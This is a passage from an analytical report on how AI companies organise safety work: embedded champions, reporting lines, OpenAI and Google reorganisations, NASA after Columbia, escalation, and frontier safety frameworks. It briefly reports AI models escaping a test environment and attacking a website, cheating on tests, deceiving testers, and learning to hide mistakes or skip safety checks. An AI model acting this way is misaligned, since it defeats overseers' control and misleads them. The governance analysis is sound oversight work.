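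These are short accounts from an organisation that promotes champions, and they include no figures. The successful company also did so many things differently that selecting interested people may have contributed little to its success. The failures are more useful, because each has a plausible remedy that an AI company could try.

### Protected time and credit towards promotion

Protected time would have addressed the second company's main problem. But Visma's experience shows that setting aside a fifth of someone's week doesn't ensure they use it. Developers there suggested involving everyone in security work, so that the team could allocate time for it when planning each short development cycle. An AI team could similarly list safety reviews in its delivery plan as tasks with owners and dates. If the manager then dropped a review to meet a deadline, the team would at least see the decision.

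If a champion has logged only three of their eight protected hours a week for a month, the central safety team should ask why.

In the two-task model, an engineer gains more from shipping than from safety work. Credit towards promotion addresses this imbalance, and one way to give it is to create several levels of champion. The successful company in OWASP's account had such a system, and Iovan and colleagues reported that Visma planned to introduce one. Snyk describes companies that award coloured belts, as in martial arts, for training, hours of security work, sharing projects and other achievements. It suggests placing champions with the highest belts in teams that work on critical services.

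An AI company could similarly require an experienced champion on a post-training team that changes rewards every day, and let a beginner look after an internal scheduling tool. The levels would help a champion's career only if promotion committees counted them alongside technical achievements. The levels should also depend on the quality of a champion's judgment, or people will collect certificates instead of asking difficult questions.

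Better rewards don't remove the risk that champions will be reluctant to upset the managers who decide on their promotion. They may even increase it, because they attract people who want promotion but have little interest in safety. A champion's record should therefore include well-founded objections that delayed the team's work, even those that turned out to be unnecessary. Otherwise the least risky way to get promoted would be to approve almost everything.

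### Rotation and handovers

Rotation would help with the third company's dependence on a few people. Champions who know they will hand over the role after a fixed term have a reason to write down what they have learned, and more developers gain experience of safety work. Fixed terms could also prevent the possessiveness that Hendy and Barlow observed in some telecare champions.

The drawback is that each new champion has to learn the job. If this takes three months, a team with one-year terms has a fully trained champion only 75 per cent of the time. Two-year terms raise that to 87.5 per cent. In the invented company with 20 teams, two-year terms would mean about ten handovers a year.

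A deputy can remove this gap by working alongside the champion for the three months before taking over. This adds three months of safety hours to every two-year term, or 12.5 per cent. If the champion has eight hours a week, the team in effect provides nine. The deputy could also cover if the champion falls ill or resigns suddenly, at least towards the end of the three months.

Two years may still be too short for an embedded specialist who needs deep knowledge of one kind of model. They could stay longer while the champions around them rotate. Rotation also gives managers a discreet way to remove someone who raises unwelcome concerns. To prevent this, the company could fix the end date in advance and require the central safety team's agreement before anyone shortens a term.

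### How Microsoft and IBM combine the roles

Microsoft's responsible AI champions combine an official role with personal interest, since its IT department recruited AI enthusiasts. People who are enthusiastic about AI may not be concerned about its risks, so a company that recruits this way should check for both. The champions also have division-level leaders above them, so they don't have to rely entirely on persuading teammates.

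IBM, which trains its own Granite models, separates the two functions. Its business units have AI ethics "focal points", who act as a first point of contact, identify concerns about projects and refer difficult cases to IBM's AI Ethics Board. A separate advocacy network is open to employees who want to promote responsible AI to colleagues. IBM can therefore use volunteers without depending on them to cover every business unit. But a business unit can contain many development teams, so a focal point may see much less of a team's daily work than a champion inside that team.

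Neither company appears to have published a comparison of its volunteers and appointees. Some evidence from health care supports giving champions the backing of leaders. Five articles in Miech and colleagues' review questioned whether one champion was enough. One found that a well-placed person could introduce a new technology alone, but that changing people's behaviour took more than one champion. Another found that a wellness programme for firefighters needed both an enthusiastic local champion and a fire chief willing to let it go ahead.

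An AI team could follow the same pattern by pairing its champion with a named senior manager. If the champion noticed that a proposed reward might teach a model to hide its mistakes, the manager would make sure the team had time to test it. This would help most when colleagues agree with the concern but feel unable to delay their work, and much less if the manager's bonus depended on the release date.

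## Whom the role reports to

A sympathetic senior manager can help a champion occasionally, but the manager who sets the champion's pay has influence all year. If that manager leads the development team, the champion hears about plans early but has to question the person who decides their promotion. If that manager runs the central safety team, the champion can object more freely but may not learn of a plan until the developers have started on it.

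### Access and independence

An objection helps only if the holder hears about a plan in time and then speaks up. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is:

chance of a timely objection = chance of hearing in time × chance of objecting after hearing

Suppose, with invented figures, that a post-training team makes 20 proposals a year that deserve an objection. A holder who reports to the development lead learns of 18 in time but objects to only nine, for fear of annoying the lead. A holder who reports to the central safety team learns of only ten in time but objects to nine. Both raise nine timely objections, but the first keeps quiet about nine other bad proposals, while the second keeps quiet about one and doesn't learn of the other ten in time.

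Raising the lower of the two chances has more effect. If the holder who reports to the central team heard about 80 per cent of the proposals in time, the overall figure would rise from 45 to 72 per cent. Persuading the same person to object every time would raise it only to 50 per cent.

A company can probably improve the role holder's access more easily than their willingness to object. It can give the holder a standing invitation to planning meetings and an automatic record of changes, and can refuse to start a training run until the holder has seen the plan. It can also count how often plans arrive late. A decision not to object is harder to detect because it leaves no record. This is a reason to start with a central reporting line and then work on access.

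However, a role holder's independence may affect their access. A team that expects the holder to object to a plan has a reason not to mention it, and would probably keep quiet about its riskiest plans. Records also leave out a lot, such as an engineer admitting over lunch that a test result looked odd, so the holder needs colleagues' trust as well as their files.

### One objection under three reporting lines

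Suppose that on Monday an engineer proposes rewarding a coding agent for finishing tasks faster. The team's embedded specialist suspects that the agent will learn to save time by skipping safety checks. The specialist wants a week-long trial, but the main training run is due to start on Friday. The table shows what happens to the objection under three reporting arrangements.

| Step | The development lead appraises the specialist | The central safety manager appraises the specialist | The two managers split the appraisal |
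|---|---|---|---|
| **Hearing the plan** | The specialist is at Monday's meeting as a member of the team | The specialist may find out on Thursday from the record of changes | The specialist has a right to attend Monday's meeting |
| **Asking for a trial** | The lead can add it to the plan at once | The team has already booked computing time and would have to give it up | The lead can add it to the plan at once |
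| **If the lead refuses** | The specialist has to drop the matter or go over the lead's head | The safety manager takes it to the lead's superior | The two managers have a day to agree, then ask the person above them both |
| **Annual appraisal** | The lead may remember the lost week | The safety manager has no stake in the release date but saw little of the work | The lead describes how useful the specialist was, and the safety manager decides the rating |
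| **Next year's budget** | The lead can spend the salary on another developer | The central team pays for the post | The central team pays for the post |

Reporting to the development lead works well if the lead cares about safety, because the team can arrange the trial without another department. It works worst when the lead and the specialist disagree. Boeing's certification staff had legal authority and still said they were pressured, so a specialist without that authority needs at least a manager outside the team.

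Splitting the appraisal between two managers keeps most of the specialist's access and protects their pay, but it takes more time. The managers can give conflicting instructions, or each can assume the other is dealing with a problem. They should agree in writing who sets the specialist's priorities in the two weeks before a release, when both will want the specialist's time.

The case for a split appraisal rests on this kind of reasoning about incentives, not on trials, and it is much stronger for specialists than for champions. Suppose both managers give ratings from 1 to 5, and the company weights them by the hours worked for each. A champion spends 20 per cent of the week on safety. If the development lead is annoyed by an objection and gives a 3 instead of a 4, the champion's overall rating falls by 0.8 points. To offset that, the safety manager would have to raise their own rating by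 four points, which is possible only if it would otherwise have been a 1.

An embedded specialist has no development work to rate, so the company can choose the weights. If the safety manager's rating counts for 75 per cent and the development lead's for 25 per cent, the same one-point drop in the lead's rating lowers the specialist's overall rating by only a quarter of a point. To give champions similar protection, the company would have to review their development ratings too, for example by asking a senior engineer from another team to check any rating that fell after a champion raised an objection.

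A central reporting line also eventually reaches one executive who is responsible for both safety and development and who settles the disputes that nobody below could. If that executive is under pressure to release the next model, the head of safety has the same problem as a champion who reports to a development lead. Recent changes at OpenAI and Google have mostly been at this level.

### OpenAI's three changes in 2026

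OpenAI had already moved safety staff closer to its other researchers. The leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly criticised the company's priorities on leaving (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that OpenAI then folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered".

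The first change of 2026 was a small one, the closing of OpenAI's mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the moves. Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, but Ropek quoted an OpenAI description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If the team mainly promoted the mission, closing it probably had little effect on anyone's ability to object to a model.

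The second change, in July, directly affected the reporting line. Maxwell Zeff of Wired obtained a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

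Chen's case for the change was mainly about access. According to the memo, OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them on shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to a statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). This is a reasonable concern. If a release cycle shrinks from six months to six weeks, a safety team that hears about a plan three weeks late misses half the cycle instead of about an eighth.

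Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The critics and Chen could both be right, since the change may make safety staff more likely to hear about a plan in time and less likely to block it. Glaese's background in alignment should help, because a leader who knows the subject can recognise a serious objection. But the reporting line will stay the same when someone else takes the post, and that person may come from the development side.

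Zeff also reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 earlier that week and had found worrying forms of misaligned behaviour in it compared with earlier models. OpenAI developed the model before the change, so the finding isn't evidence against the new structure, but it does show that the old structure didn't prevent the release of such a model.

The third change is in dispute. In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team after the report appeared. Engadget corrected its story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team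 that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

| Claim about the preparedness team | What each side has stated |
|---|---|
| Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads it | Both sides agree |
| Different senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks | Both sides agree |
| The team no longer exists | The Financial Times reported this, and OpenAI denies it |
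| The people responsible work inside the teams that ship products | TNW described it this way at first; OpenAI's reply is that they all report to the head of safety |

The reporting line in the last row matters more than whether the team has kept its name. OpenAI states that the people responsible for each risk report to the head of safety. If so, they still have a central reporting line. If they reported to product team managers instead, they would have the same conflict as a champion who reports to a development lead.

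An earlier job advertisement fits OpenAI's account. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that the next head of preparedness would work within the Safety Systems organisation, so the post was already in the head of safety's department. On this reading, OpenAI removed one layer of management at the end of July. The change earlier that month mattered more because it put the head of safety under someone who also runs research.

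OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the latest restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported his defense and also quoted a Financial Times source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. TNW presented both arguments fairly. When one team handles all risk work, its warnings can pile up far from the engineers, but when the work is divided by subject, there may be nobody who assesses the overall risk. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at deceiving its testers might not alarm the expert on either subject, although the combination could be dangerous.

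OpenAI imposed its August restrictions on the Astra model soon after the reported break-up, so someone at the company could still slow down a model. But OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision, as TNW pointed out, so supporters and critics of the new structure can both cite the decision as evidence. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the reorganisation around Heidecke's departure was a cover for cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

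Turnover among safety managers may do as much damage as any particular reporting structure. Three people have led safety systems since 2024, and Scandinaro led preparedness for about five months. An embedded specialist whose objection annoys a development lead depends on a safety manager who remembers, months later, why the objection was right. If that manager has left, the specialist needs a written record of the reasons.

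The only relevant change since then was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and may be a well-informed listener for safety staff, but a board committee doesn't normally set an engineer's pay.

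### Google's moves towards and away from the model builders

Google has used both kinds of reporting line at once. In April 2024, Sundar Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that responsible AI teams would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved some other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety department.

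In August 2026, Google decided to move a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email about the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically.

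Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that the move raised fears about the team's ability to detect threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

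The objection about access is easy to understand, because testers outside the organisation that builds a model have fewer chances to hear about its next version. The objection about independence is less obvious, since the team would no longer work in the organisation whose models it tests. But global affairs has to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a test showing that Gemini could help someone make a weapon would make that harder. Moving safety staff away from the developers makes the staff more independent only if their new managers care less about the test results.

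In 2022, Google moved a team that reviewed AI projects for ethical problems into the compliance unit of global affairs. The company said the purpose was more centralised governance, but *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some members feared their work would shift towards protecting Google instead of preventing harm to consumers. Their fears are not evidence that the team's reviews became weaker, and neither the 2022 nor the 2026 reports compare a team's findings before and after a move.

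Some of the unhappiness in 2026 may also have had other causes, since DeepMind's staff were already upset about losing their separate identity. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that losing Demis Hassabis as chief executive, with no successor, meant the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. People in that situation might object to almost any transfer.

Google could easily check the staff's prediction about access. It could record how many days before each release the testers receive the model, and how often the released version differs from the one they tested. If the testers had three weeks on average before the transfer and have one week a year later, they have less access, regardless of their place on the organisation chart. Independence would be harder to check, but Google could ask outside experts to compare the first drafts of the testers' reports with the final versions.

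OpenAI and Google both defended their changes in 2026 as bringing people closer together. OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its researchers, while Google moved its responsibility staff away from the model builders and closer to other responsibility teams. "Integration" can therefore describe almost any reorganisation, so staff should ask which meetings they will attend and who will decide their pay.

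### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA has a much longer record of changing who its safety staff answer to. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its main report that August and devoted much of it to NASA's organisation.

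While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam and had all the access an embedded specialist could want, but it made no difference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they went along with the analysis instead of challenging it.

One reason was that the shuttle's safety organisations got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, whose work they were supposed to check. They also had little capacity for detailed analysis. In the board's view, this weakened them as independent advisers and allowed pressure over cost and schedule to influence safety discussions, even if nobody intended it.

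NASA had received similar advice in 1986, when the presidential commission on the loss of the shuttle Challenger recommended a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia board found that the office never received that authority, and that safety staff elsewhere still depended on programmes and NASA's regional centres for funding. An AI company could make the same mistake if it appointed a chief safety officer but left each development team to pay for its own safety specialist.

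Even an independent, well-funded safety office at NASA would have missed the fault that destroyed Challenger if it hadn't heard from the people who knew about it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, that some people at NASA and its contractors did know. They were scattered across many teams, and nobody put their knowledge together.

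The Columbia board recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over everyone working on shuttle safety. It also called for a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This body would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement.

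NASA responded in 2003 by setting up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers run their own tests and analyses for projects across the agency. It then gave selected engineers independent authority over technical standards. From 2006, it placed this authority mainly in the engineering and safety departments of its centres and funded it separately from the programmes. These engineers could work closely with a programme without depending on its manager, an arrangement similar to posting a central safety specialist to an AI team. They could also take a disagreement up to NASA's administrator.

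When shuttle flights resumed in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flights again for almost a year. In June 2006, under the new arrangement, the agency's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both recommended against the next launch because foam could still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight was safe. They didn't appeal his decision, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

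This was a clear improvement on 2003, even though the objectors lost. They made their case openly to the person with the authority to decide, explained what would make the risk tolerable, and kept their jobs. The decision also relied on a specific fallback for the crew. If an AI company's chief executive overrules the head of safety's objection to a release, the company should similarly have to name the safeguard it is relying on.

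It is harder to tell whether the changes made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions before retiring it in 2011 and lost no more crews. But it had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by the time of the Columbia accident. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been:

(1 − 2/113)^22 ≈ 0.68, or 68 per cent

So NASA would probably have had the same safe record without any improvement. It had also altered the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit, and these changes may have improved safety more than the new reporting lines did. Some people also doubted that the culture had changed. Seven members of the outside group that checked NASA's return to flight wrote a separate criticism of the agency's leadership.

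NASA's experience with funding should carry over well to AI companies, because anyone who controls a team's budget can shrink it, whatever the team works on. But NASA launched the shuttle only a few times a year and held a formal review each time, whereas an AI team may make 150 changes in a week. An independent authority in an AI company could not examine every change, but it could decide every waiver request, such as one to release a model without repeating a dangerous-capability test.

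NASA's top executive also differs from an AI company's. The administrator answers to the president and Congress and gains nothing financially from a launch, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it reorganised its safety teams. Giving the final decision to the top executive therefore offers less protection in an AI company than at NASA, although it is still better than leaving it to the manager of one product.

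### Ethicists inside AI projects

In *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (2020), McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, a group of AI engineers, ethicists and social scientists, accepted that the expert would work very closely with the developers. They suggested placing ethicists in development teams to help notice and deal with ethical problems throughout a project, instead of reviewing the product at the end. Their argument, like OpenAI's in 2026, was about access.

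Their proposal is a short commentary and includes no trial. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem et al., 2025) later described methods that had helped in medical AI projects. Some of these take the ethicist outside the team, for example to interview people whom the technology will affect. That could help the ethicist keep some distance from the developers, who are then no longer the only source of information. An embedded safety specialist could likewise talk regularly to the people who investigate misuse of the company's released models.

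These ethicists worked on research projects, where the pressure to release a product is probably weaker than in a frontier AI company. In a company, one ethicist may also have far too much to cover. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left in 2026 after less than a year. Her short stay doesn't explain why she left, but one person could not have attended the weekly meetings of every team that trains or releases a model, so most of those teams would have had no embedded ethicist.

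Someone who works inside a team can lose their detachment even without pressure from managers. Kroll and colleagues recall the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger, which introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" for an organisation's gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal. The Columbia board saw the same pattern with foam, which had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and which managers had come to see mainly as a maintenance problem. A specialist who has watched an AI model cheat on a few tests in every training run may similarly stop reporting it, sincerely believing that it doesn't matter.

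A specialist's idea of what is normal comes from daily work with the team, so a different manager won't necessarily change it. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and organisations that welcome "curmudgeons" (relentlessly critical people). They also warn that common approaches to AI safety can shift responsibility onto front-line developers. Responsibility could shift onto safety champions in the same way if a company appointed one in every team and then cut its central safety staff.

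Two habits may help specialists stay independent of the development team. They could spend one day a week with the central safety team, discussing cases with people who haven't grown used to the model's faults. They could also write down, before a planning meeting, which results would worry them. If a specialist has set the limit for cheating at 2 per cent of tests and the model then cheats on 8 per cent, the team has to explain why the limit should change.

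## How a concern reaches the people who can stop a release

If the team's explanation is unconvincing, the specialist has to take the concern to someone with the authority to delay the release. That person is often several managers away, and the concern can get lost on the way without anyone deciding to suppress it.

### One concern, followed for a week

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model on Monday. On the Tuesday before, the post-training team's champion reads the test records and notices that the biological-weapons test used version 12 of the model. The team plans to release version 14, which has had two more rounds of training. Nobody has checked whether the old result still holds.

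| When | Who hears it and what they do | What goes on record | How the concern can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday, 10 am** | The champion tells the development lead and the central safety team in one message | Both version numbers, the test date, the training since then, and a request to repeat the test | The champion only mentions it in the corridor, and the lead forgets |
| **Tuesday, 5 pm** | The lead agrees to a new test or refuses | The answer and the reasons for it | The lead calls the changes minor, and the champion drops the matter |
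| **Wednesday, noon** | A safety specialist judges whether the extra training could have changed the result | The judgment, and how confident the specialist is | The specialist is on leave, and nobody else reads the messages |
| **Thursday, noon** | The head of safety recommends a new test or a release without one | The recommendation and any disagreement | A summary reads "biological tests complete" and leaves out the version |
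| **Friday, noon** | The executive responsible for the release decides | The decision, the reasons and the executive's name | The concern is one line in a 40-page file |
| **Monday, before release** | An engineer compares the model's version number with the one in the decision | A match, or a halt | The team has switched to version 15 over the weekend |

Thursday's summary is probably the most dangerous point, because someone can honestly write "biological tests complete" even if the version tested isn't the one due for release. A release form that asks for both versions would reveal the difference with little extra work.

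If the champion had told only the development lead, the concern would have depended on the lead, the specialist and the head of safety each passing it on. If each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so accurately, the executive would have had a 73 per cent chance of hearing it accurately (0.9³). Copying the message to the release committee's secretary, with the same 90 per cent reliability, would have raised that to about 97 per cent. This assumes that the two routes fail independently, which they wouldn't if everyone relied on the same misleading summary.

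The company also has to decide whether a release should wait if nobody answers a concern by the deadline. Waiting gives managers a reason to reply, whereas if the release goes ahead, a busy manager can override a concern by not replying.

Even a perfect escalation may come too late. If the test takes ten days, a concern raised on Tuesday can't lead to a new result by Monday, so the executive has to choose between delaying the release and guessing the result. Software could compare the version numbers after every round of training and alert the champion weeks earlier. The champion would still have to explain why the difference matters and make sure somebody answers.

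### Advice, hold power and veto

The champion in the example can only advise, so the company may release the model despite the concern. With hold power, the champion could stop the release until someone else had reviewed the concern. With a veto, the release would stay stopped until the champion agreed to it.

Champions with more authority catch more problems, but their false alarms also cause more delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that champions raise 25 concerns a year about releases, of which five are real problems and 20 are false alarms. Each new test delays a release by five days.

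- **Advice:** development leads order a new test for three of the real problems and four of the false alarms.
- **Hold power:** every concern stops the release for a two-day review. The reviewers then order a new test for four of the real problems and two of the false alarms.
- **Veto:** the champion insists on a new test every time.

| Authority | Real problems that reach release | Days lost to false alarms |
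|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Hold power | 1 | (20 × 2) + (2 × 5) = 50 |
| Veto | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |

Replacing advice with hold power catches one more problem but adds 30 days of delay. Replacing hold power with a veto catches another and adds 50 more days. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the problem. A company might reasonably reject a 30-day delay to stop a coding assistant from sometimes skipping tests, since it can fix that in an update. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the company was about to publish its weights, a 50-day delay would be well worth it.

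The veto's perfect record also depends on the champion using it. Someone who alone can block a release carries all the blame for a mistaken delay, and a veto gives managers even more reason to prefer a lenient champion or keep a strict one uninformed. If a champion with a veto stayed silent about two of the five real problems, those two would reach release, the same number as when the champion can only advise. Hold power is easier to use because a reviewer settles the question within days.

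Toyota's factories use a form of hold power. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, which encourages workers to report small doubts. An AI review usually takes much longer than checking a loose bolt, so a company would have to keep reviewers available to keep disruption from its holds similarly low.

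A company can reasonably let champions hold a release over a short list of checkable faults, such as a test on the wrong version, and let embedded specialists hold one over matters of judgment as well. If the company wants a veto, it should give it to someone senior who can see every release. It should also check how often reviewers uphold each person's holds. A champion may need training if their holds are never justified, and is probably keeping quiet about some real problems if they have never raised a false alarm.

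### The officers and committees that decide

Of the 12 published safety policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but someone still has to decide that a condition applies.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards was good enough. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The company also promised to ask for comments from internal teams that could see the relevant work, which could include development teams. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 and now publishes regular risk reports on its models.

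OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, relies on a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's safety leaders. The group approves the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, and reviews test results and safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which may reject it or decide without waiting for the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a champion could find out whether a concern had reached the group.

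The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as examples of bodies that could approve a plan for a model with dangerous capabilities. Google has since revised the framework. Dividing the work among several councils brings in more expertise, but an engineer with an urgent concern may not know which one to contact.

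None of these versions creates a post inside a development team. Amazon's framework comes closest in one respect, because it makes the development team responsible for safeguards, though not any particular person. METR quotes its rule that "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a danger threshold.

The champion who found the outdated test would therefore have to go through the normal chain of managers or use a channel for reporting breaches. Reporting a breach sounds like an accusation, which may discourage someone who only wants a test repeated. A company could avoid this by requiring the champion to confirm, in every report to the deciding body, which version the testers used.

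### How the frameworks scored on governance

Written policies often leave the final decision vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

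The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A framework that never mentioned a practice scored zero, and firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. One person did the initial scoring of the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Governance, which counted for a quarter of the total, covered decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

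| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **18%** |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent on governance. The gap between that score and the median was wider than in any other part of the assessment. Companies could therefore improve their governance commitments a good deal by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

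Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. A champion at one of those seven could not learn from the published framework whether anyone independent checks how managers handle concerns.

The scores measure published documents rather than behaviour, so a company would score badly if its excellent procedures were unpublished and could score well while ignoring its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's high position. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which is no longer in force.

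### The three lines model

The missing audits matter because of how large organisations usually divide responsibility for risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls its version the three lines model. In the first line, the people whose work creates a risk have to manage it. The second line gives them expert help, monitors them and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

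Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the three-lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Research and product teams form the first line, and specialists in risk, compliance and safety form the second. Schuett argued that the model could reveal unmanaged risks, make existing safety practices more effective and help the board oversee management. He based this argument on how the model works in other industries and did not test it in an AI company.

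A safety champion belongs to the first line because champions are developers whose own work creates the risk. An embedded specialist who reports to the central safety team is harder to place. The specialist's manager is in the second line, but a specialist who helps choose a reward can't independently review it. The company should therefore treat the specialist's daily work as first-line work and have somebody else check it.

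The outdated test shows why the other lines are necessary. Suppose each of the company's 20 teams tests the wrong version once every two years. Each champion would see an isolated mistake, but the central safety team would see ten cases a year and could change the release process for everyone. An auditor would sample past releases to check whether the new process worked. The auditor might also discover that the central team had been approving exceptions without reading them, which neither the champions nor the central team would be likely to report.

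Three lines can still fail together. If the champion, the central team and the auditor all rely on a database that labels version 12 as version 14, all three will approve the release. At least one of them should check the model files directly.

Many banks had three lines of defence before they got into serious trouble. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the system had failed partly because the lines were blurred, and partly because the front-line staff who earned the revenue dominated the staff in risk, compliance and audit. At an AI company, the developers of the most profitable model could easily dominate the safety staff in the same way.

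### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, divides responsibility in a similar way. Signing is voluntary, but Stelling and colleagues explain that it gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

The chapter lists four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the risk management works. The owners would normally be the executives who run research or products, who can delegate duties to the managers of particular research areas. An embedded role fits naturally under those managers, although the code doesn't require one.

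A company can meet this part of the code by assigning support and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's decision in July to put safety under an executive who also has research responsibilities would not fit that description by itself. The company would need to give the monitoring role to another executive, or show in some other way that it had divided the responsibilities suitably.

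The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety specialist who convinces colleagues that a test should be repeated can't run it if the development team has reserved all the machines.

Under the code, signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, and pay and other incentives that don't encourage excessive risk-taking. Two other signs are that anonymous surveys find employees comfortable raising concerns and aware of where to take them, and that the company acts on the reports it receives. A company could use the same surveys to compare teams with and without a champion, provided each group is large enough to keep the answers anonymous.

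### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Champions, central safety staff and internal auditors all depend on the company for their pay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company also have outsiders working inside it. He wanted them to verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. They could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

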